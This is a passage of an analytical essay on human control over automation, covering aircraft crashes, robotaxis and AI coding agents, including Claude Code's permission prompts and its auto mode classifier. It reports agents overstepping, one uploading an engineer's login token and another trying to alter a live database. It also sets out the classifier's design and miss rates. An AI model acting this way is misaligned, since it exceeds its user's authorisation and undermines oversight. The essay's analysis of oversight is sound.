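The problem is unresolved. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026). Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Even if a system was on, the software or the driver's trust in it may not have caused the crash.

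### The Boeing 737 MAX

The drivers in these crashes had working controls and didn't use them. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners fought for control and lost. The two crashes killed 346 people, and both began with the same sequence:

1. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.
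2. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. That sensor falsely indicated that the nose was far too high.
3. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go.
4. The pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column, which warned of a stall that wasn't happening, and with conflicting speed and altitude readings.

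In October 2018, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered the aircraft's software more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. Each time, his override worked only temporarily.

For a lasting override, the pilots could use two switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail. Shneiderman slightly overstates the problem when he says that Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override, because they had learned a checklist that used these switches if the tail kept moving by itself. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, and the software moved the tail in bursts, so the fault didn't look like the one in their training. The evening before the crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely.

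Boeing also overestimated how quickly pilots would react. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report on the MAX that the company had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Telling pilots about the system didn't prevent the second crash. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the US regulator reminded crews to use the switches that cut power to the tail's motor. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, but the plane was flying too fast for them to easily move the tail with the hand wheel. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

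Before the MAX could return to service, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never push harder than pilots can counteract with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. These changes made the software more reliable and gave pilots more control over it, the combination Shneiderman hopes for.

The MAX is an odd example of what Shneiderman calls "excessive automation", because MCAS was one small function that worked only while pilots were flying by hand. The aircraft otherwise responded to their controls. The crashes show that even a little automation can take away control if it acts on bad data, doesn't show what it is doing and keeps undoing the user's corrections.

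Documentation alone doesn't make a system easy to follow, either. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes how a pilot landing Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013 moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled the plane's speed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. The plane slowed too much, and they tried to climb away too late, at about 100 feet. Sheridan warns that recovering manual control can take much longer than designers expect.

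### Limits on pilots

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed the limits of safe flight. In a modern Airbus, the computers that carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail normally keep the aircraft within certain limits. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest safe climb angle instead of a stall, and can't bank beyond 67 degrees. In Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls resist the pilot instead. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back toward level flight, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

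A hard limit lets a pilot react at once without worrying about going too far. When an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back in the last seconds before landing on the Hudson River, and the NTSB credited the limits with removing the risk of a stall. Shneiderman's opponents tend to overlook this kind of control, in which the pilot gets the most lift from the wings by giving up the ability to stall the aircraft.

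However, a hard limit depends on accurate data. In 2008, faulty data made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push its nose down sharply, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft didn't respond at first. Boeing's approach guards against this kind of failure and against emergencies that no designer foresaw, in which straining the aircraft might be better than hitting a mountain.

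The limits can also disappear when pilots most need them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. The autopilot switched off, and so did the protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes later. The pilots had more time than any driver in a takeover study, but they never worked out what was happening. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and the pilots may also have relied on a limit that was no longer there.

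The two companies' safety records don't show which approach is better, because accidents that depend on these limits are very rare and the aircraft differ in many other ways. But "pilot control" is too simple a description of Boeing's philosophy, since Boeing let pilots push through limits but also built MCAS into the MAX.

### A machine that waits until the last moment

Sheridan suggests that if a person must act within a well-defined time and doesn't, automation should take control, at least to give the person time to recover. He then asks how long the automation should wait. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, waits about as long as it can while still avoiding a crash.

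The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It also calculates the path the aircraft would take if it recovered immediately. Just before it would be too late to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it. Its developers' first requirement was that it do no harm, their second was that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third was that it avoid collisions.

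In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived toward the desert faster than the speed of sound. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student woke up and flew on. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots.

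Counting a save means judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. That is easy to accept if the pilot was unconscious, but less certain if the pilot was distracted and might have looked up. The developers also have an interest in a high count. Even so, the system is one of the strongest examples for Shneiderman's side. It intervenes as drastically as MCAS did, but a conscious pilot who is flying normally almost never notices it. It takes over only when the pilot has stopped exercising control or is about to lose it permanently.

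The solution works so well because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, and an accurate map shows where the ground is. Automatic emergency braking in cars follows the same idea, but it is harder to get right because the system has to recognize a stopped car or a child from sensor data, and braking by mistake on a motorway can cause a crash. It failed to act in both BlueCruise crashes, and the NTSB thought those crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities at the time.

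### Cars without a driver

In his chart, Shneiderman rates the cars of 1980 as high in human control and modest in automation, and the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated but with too little human control. He hopes that cars will have high levels of both by 2040, and expects manufacturers to achieve this by adding and refining features such as collision avoidance. But he expects these features to reduce the need for driver control, so the regional centres would exercise much of the human control over his 2040 cars.

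Driverless taxis have skipped most of these steps. A passenger in a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, can choose the destination, ask the car to pull over or call for help, but can't steer or brake. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. On the same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

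Removing the driver's controls also removes the takeover problem, because nobody has to wake up, look at the road and act within three seconds. The car must then handle every emergency itself, or at least stop safely, and the question is whether it does this better than people would.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the plausible range was wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported on its safety website a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

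A separate study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 2024, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had two injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to have about 26. The cars still had about 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of the newest vehicles, so modern brakes and sensors alone probably don't explain the difference.

Waymo took part in all of these studies and decides where and when its cars operate. But other people file the insurance claims, and the differences are large enough that a moderate bias wouldn't remove them. The studies provide weaker evidence about deaths, which are too rare for a precise comparison. US roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect fewer than two in 127 million miles.

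One company's results also don't apply to another. The Cybercab is too new to have a meaningful crash rate, and Tesla's figures for Autopilot concern cars with a driver. NHTSA warned in 2024 that the crashes Tesla learned of automatically were mostly those that set off airbags or similar devices, while airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police. Comparing Tesla's figures with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Autopilot look much safer than it is.

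### What remote staff can do

Driverless taxis still get help from people. When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, for example at a blocked road, it can send pictures and a question to a remote worker. The worker can say which lane is closed or suggest a path, but the software does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This resembles the Mars rovers in Shneiderman's account of control over different time frames, though Waymo's remote workers have less time to think than rover operators do.

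Remote workers can't prevent a crash that develops in two seconds. They first have to receive the request, understand an unfamiliar street and reply, so the car must be able to wait safely. They can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at the same time. Waymo said the backlog delayed replies, and some cars blocked traffic. If 200 cars send requests at the same moment and 20 workers each need 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits five minutes.

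A human worker's approval can therefore help a driverless car with unusual problems that aren't urgent, as long as few cars need it at once. But it would be misleading to say that the worker controls the driving, because the worker only answers questions the car sends and never learns of dangers the car doesn't detect.

### Where the control went

In a driverless taxi, most control has moved from the people in the car to the company and its regulators. The passenger can still choose the destination and stop the car, but the company decides where its cars may go, how cautiously they drive and when to withdraw them. Regulators can require changes or end the service for a whole fleet, which no passenger can do. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

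But nobody controls the individual manoeuvre as it happens, just as nobody controls an airbag as it deploys. The crash figures suggest that giving up this control can be worthwhile, and doing so is easier to defend when the company and regulator can respond quickly to a pattern of bad decisions.

That response can be slow. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, citing three videos, that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). A passenger who sees the school-zone sign can't slow the robotaxi immediately, as a driver could, and can only ask it to stop. If the allegation is true, though, one software update could slow every car in the fleet.

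## AI agents that ask for approval or run on their own

Someone who gives an AI agent a job on their own computer may have every form of control, whereas a robotaxi passenger can choose little besides the destination. A coding agent, for example, writes and runs software. Its user types an instruction, such as "make the login page load faster", and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. The whole job may take seconds or hours.

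The user sets the goal and can add limits, such as a folder to leave alone. Some agents then propose a plan that the user can accept, change or reject. While working, the agent may show a permission prompt, which describes its next action, and wait for a yes or no. The user can turn on automatic approval for some or all actions, and can interrupt at any time to give new instructions or take over. Afterwards, the user can review the changes and undo some of them. Code edits are usually easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions, but the user can't take back an email the agent has sent.

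### Approval fatigue

Asking users to approve every action may give them less control than it seems to. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked for these approvals by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and says the constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and suggests that many users click through by reflex.

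A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are approving actions without checking them. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a careful user who refused only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9% of actions. As with other controls that people seldom use, the important measure is how often they refuse when they should.

Anthropic tested whether people who approve an AI agent's commands would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5%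 when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than programmers with real projects. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who don't read the prompts get through them faster and so were more likely to reach 50. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

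Approving every step therefore gives people less control in practice than in theory. If an agent asks 200 questions a day and each needs 15 seconds of thought, its user will spend 50 minutes answering them. Like the reviewer with time for one decision in ten, the user can refuse any request but can't properly consider them all. Mitchell and colleagues see this as one way that oversight wears down the people doing it.

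Constant prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed all permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Requiring an agent to always ask can therefore leave some users less protected than requiring it to ask occasionally.

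However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and rejecting one may be a normal way to refine it. But plans are also better suited to human approval than single commands, because they come up less often and concern what the user wants done.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

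Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and may have developed better instincts for when to intervene. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Many experienced users may instead have stopped checking what their agents do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure alone doesn't show that they have stopped checking, because most turns may need no interruption and the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. But the average rates of approval and interruption can't show whether the users who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt.

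Suppose experienced users turn on automatic approval in 40% of sessions, and all sessions have the same number of turns. The table shows two ways to get the same overall interruption rate.

| What users do | Turns interrupted with automatic approval | Turns interrupted without it | All turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the work they no longer approve | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Stop checking that work, and interrupt mostly during harder jobs that they still approve step by step | 3% | 13% | 9% |

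Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and beginners may approve each action only because the default settings require it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. If their turns last twice as long as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of them means interrupting less often per minute than beginners do.

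People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue on their own.

Counting interruptions also misses what users do afterwards. A programmer who lets the agent run undisturbed and then reads every changed line may have far more control over the code than one who interrupts twice and never reads the result. Researchers could separate the two readings by comparing how many planted errors users catch with and without automatic approval.

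Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These stops let users make decisions without watching the agent, but only when the agent identifies a decision to be made. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

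The company concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The experiment with the dangerous commands supports the advice against requiring approval better than the February data do. The advice to focus on monitoring and intervention needs evidence that people who could intervene notice when they should.

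### Automatic permission modes

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier, a separate AI check that allows or blocks them, instead of asking the user. As Anthropic first described the system, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly because the user can review and reverse the edits. The classifier checks most other actions, such as running shell commands and changing files elsewhere.

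The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns approval decisions to the user.

In auto mode, the user's original request has to serve as permission. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Users make fewer decisions while the agent works, but they can set rules beforehand about which destinations to trust and which actions to forbid.

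Auto mode blocked far more of the experiment's dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers are typical, adding human approval to auto mode would stop very few additional commands of this kind.

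Real mistakes are harder to judge than clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite its history.

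In the same test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would stop about eight of those, along with about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That would be intolerable if each mistake ended the job, but the agent usually tries another way.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

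Other companies have reached a similar design. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier that reviews actions in the coding tool Cursor and can open files to see what a command would do. They report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. These figures show that people see fewer prompts, but they don't measure whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

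Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, "absolutely" believes that auto mode is better than asking people to approve action after action (Willison, 2026). But he notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the harmful commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

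His caution seems right, though how auto mode compares depends on what it replaces. It is a clear improvement for someone who has switched off every check, but Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each command carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Blocking dangerous actions is also only part of control. A classifier can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it doesn't check whether the user would have preferred a simpler login page. If users stop reviewing what the agent does, they may be safer than before and still get software they didn't want. This risk matters more outside programming. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but its published comparison with human approval covers only Claude Code, where people can test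 the results and often reverse them.

### Letting people edit the plan

Some researchers have tried to give users fewer but more important decisions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses a web browser for the user. It first lists its planned steps in ordinary language, and the user can rewrite them. While the agent works, the user can pause it, take over the browser and hand the browser back. The agent asks permission only for actions that might be irreversible, such as uploading a file.

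Twelve people used it for an hour each and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing the prices of aquarium passes and daily tickets. They often edited the plan before the work began, usually to add personal preferences, and the safeguards made several of them more comfortable leaving the agent alone. Changing the plan later worked less reliably. One participant complained that the agent seemed to stick to its own plan and ignored an added option.

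Half of the participants saw no need for the agent to ask for approval before adding an item to a shopping cart, but people did want to approve payments. Four wanted an option besides yes or no so that they could change what the agent was about to do.

People didn't always use the controls, even when the controls were good. One participant reviewed the code and every screenshot, but another only glanced at the results. A third noticed that the agent wasn't taking aquarium prices from the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The participants all worked for a large tech firm and were familiar with agents, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which seems to draw on the same sessions. People with less experience might check even less, or be more suspicious.

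Mozannar and colleagues also tested the prototype on 162 questions that required skills such as web research. It answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The simulated user was another AI model, which doesn't get bored as a person might. It had a human-written plan for each question and supplied the final answer itself when the agent failed to give one. The gain therefore shows how valuable a little extra information can be, but it doesn't measure how well people use the controls.

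*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compares a plan-editing tool with an ordinary chat window, using the same underlying agent for both. The tool helps scientists search and summarize research papers. Users can edit each step of the plan, assign the step to themselves or the agent, correct its output and run it again. The comparison is close to a direct test of Shneiderman's argument, because the automation stays nearly the same while the user's control varies.

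Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and chat on questions from their own projects. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Ratings of ease of use didn't differ significantly, so the extra controls didn't seem to make Cocoa harder to use. People also spent less of the session just looking at output with Cocoa (34%, compared with 54% with chat) and more of it correcting the output. They edited about a third of the plan's steps.

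But participants didn't rate Cocoa's results as significantly more useful, and the median rating was 3.5 for both versions. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and nobody independently judged the quality of the work. The study is good evidence that designers can add control without reducing automation or ease of use, but it doesn't show that the control leads to better research.

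When seven of the researchers used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps, such as reading papers closely and working out what was new about an idea, for themselves than they had in the lab. But Claude Code's users delegated more as they gained experience. The difference may be due to the kind of work. The researchers valued some of their work for its own sake or didn't trust the agent with it, while programmers may be glad to delegate routine commands.

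Both studies used AI models from 2024 or early 2025. Agents have since become far more capable, so users now have fewer errors to correct, but they still lack information about preferences that users haven't stated.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, shows how plan editing can go wrong. In a simulation, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning and execution. The agents could work well when they had a good plan and the user was involved where necessary during execution. But plans that merely seemed plausible easily led people to misplace their trust. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of the findings, taking part in execution could greatly improve performance but was mentally demanding.

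Approving a plan can't fully replace watching the work. A plan's main advantage over 200 permission prompts is that it is short enough to read, but a user who doesn't know enough to spot a bad plan will approve it confidently. An interface could involve the user only in the steps where a mistake would be serious, and let the agent carry out the rest.

### Agents that stay within their limits

All of these controls depend on the agent doing only what its user has authorized. Any limit a developer sets on the agent's autonomy also depends on the agent keeping to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of treating it as an inevitable result of the agent's abilities.

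Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents overstepped. One agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. The company blames overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative in a way the user hadn't intended. A user can approve a sensible plan, set clear limits and still lose control if the agent then does something else.

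Users therefore need to know which limits work only if the agent obeys them. An instruction not to touch the customer database is one such limit. If the agent has no password for the database and no other way to reach it, the limit holds whatever the agent tries to do, so it works more like one of Shneiderman's interlocks. Willison prefers to restrict access in this way.

Such limits have drawbacks. Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated area in which an agent can do little damage, as safe but hard to maintain. Each new ability needs its own configuration, and anything that requires access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. An agent that can't reach the database can't repair it, so for that task the user has to give up some automation to get the protection. For other tasks, a firm limit allows more automation, because a programmer who knows that an agent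 can't reach anything important can let it work all night without approving any commands.

Most users can't test whether an agent will respect its limits. It might behave well through hundreds of ordinary sessions and overstep in an unusual one, and few people would run enough trials to discover this. The company that builds the agent can run many more, so users depend on it to find such problems before release.
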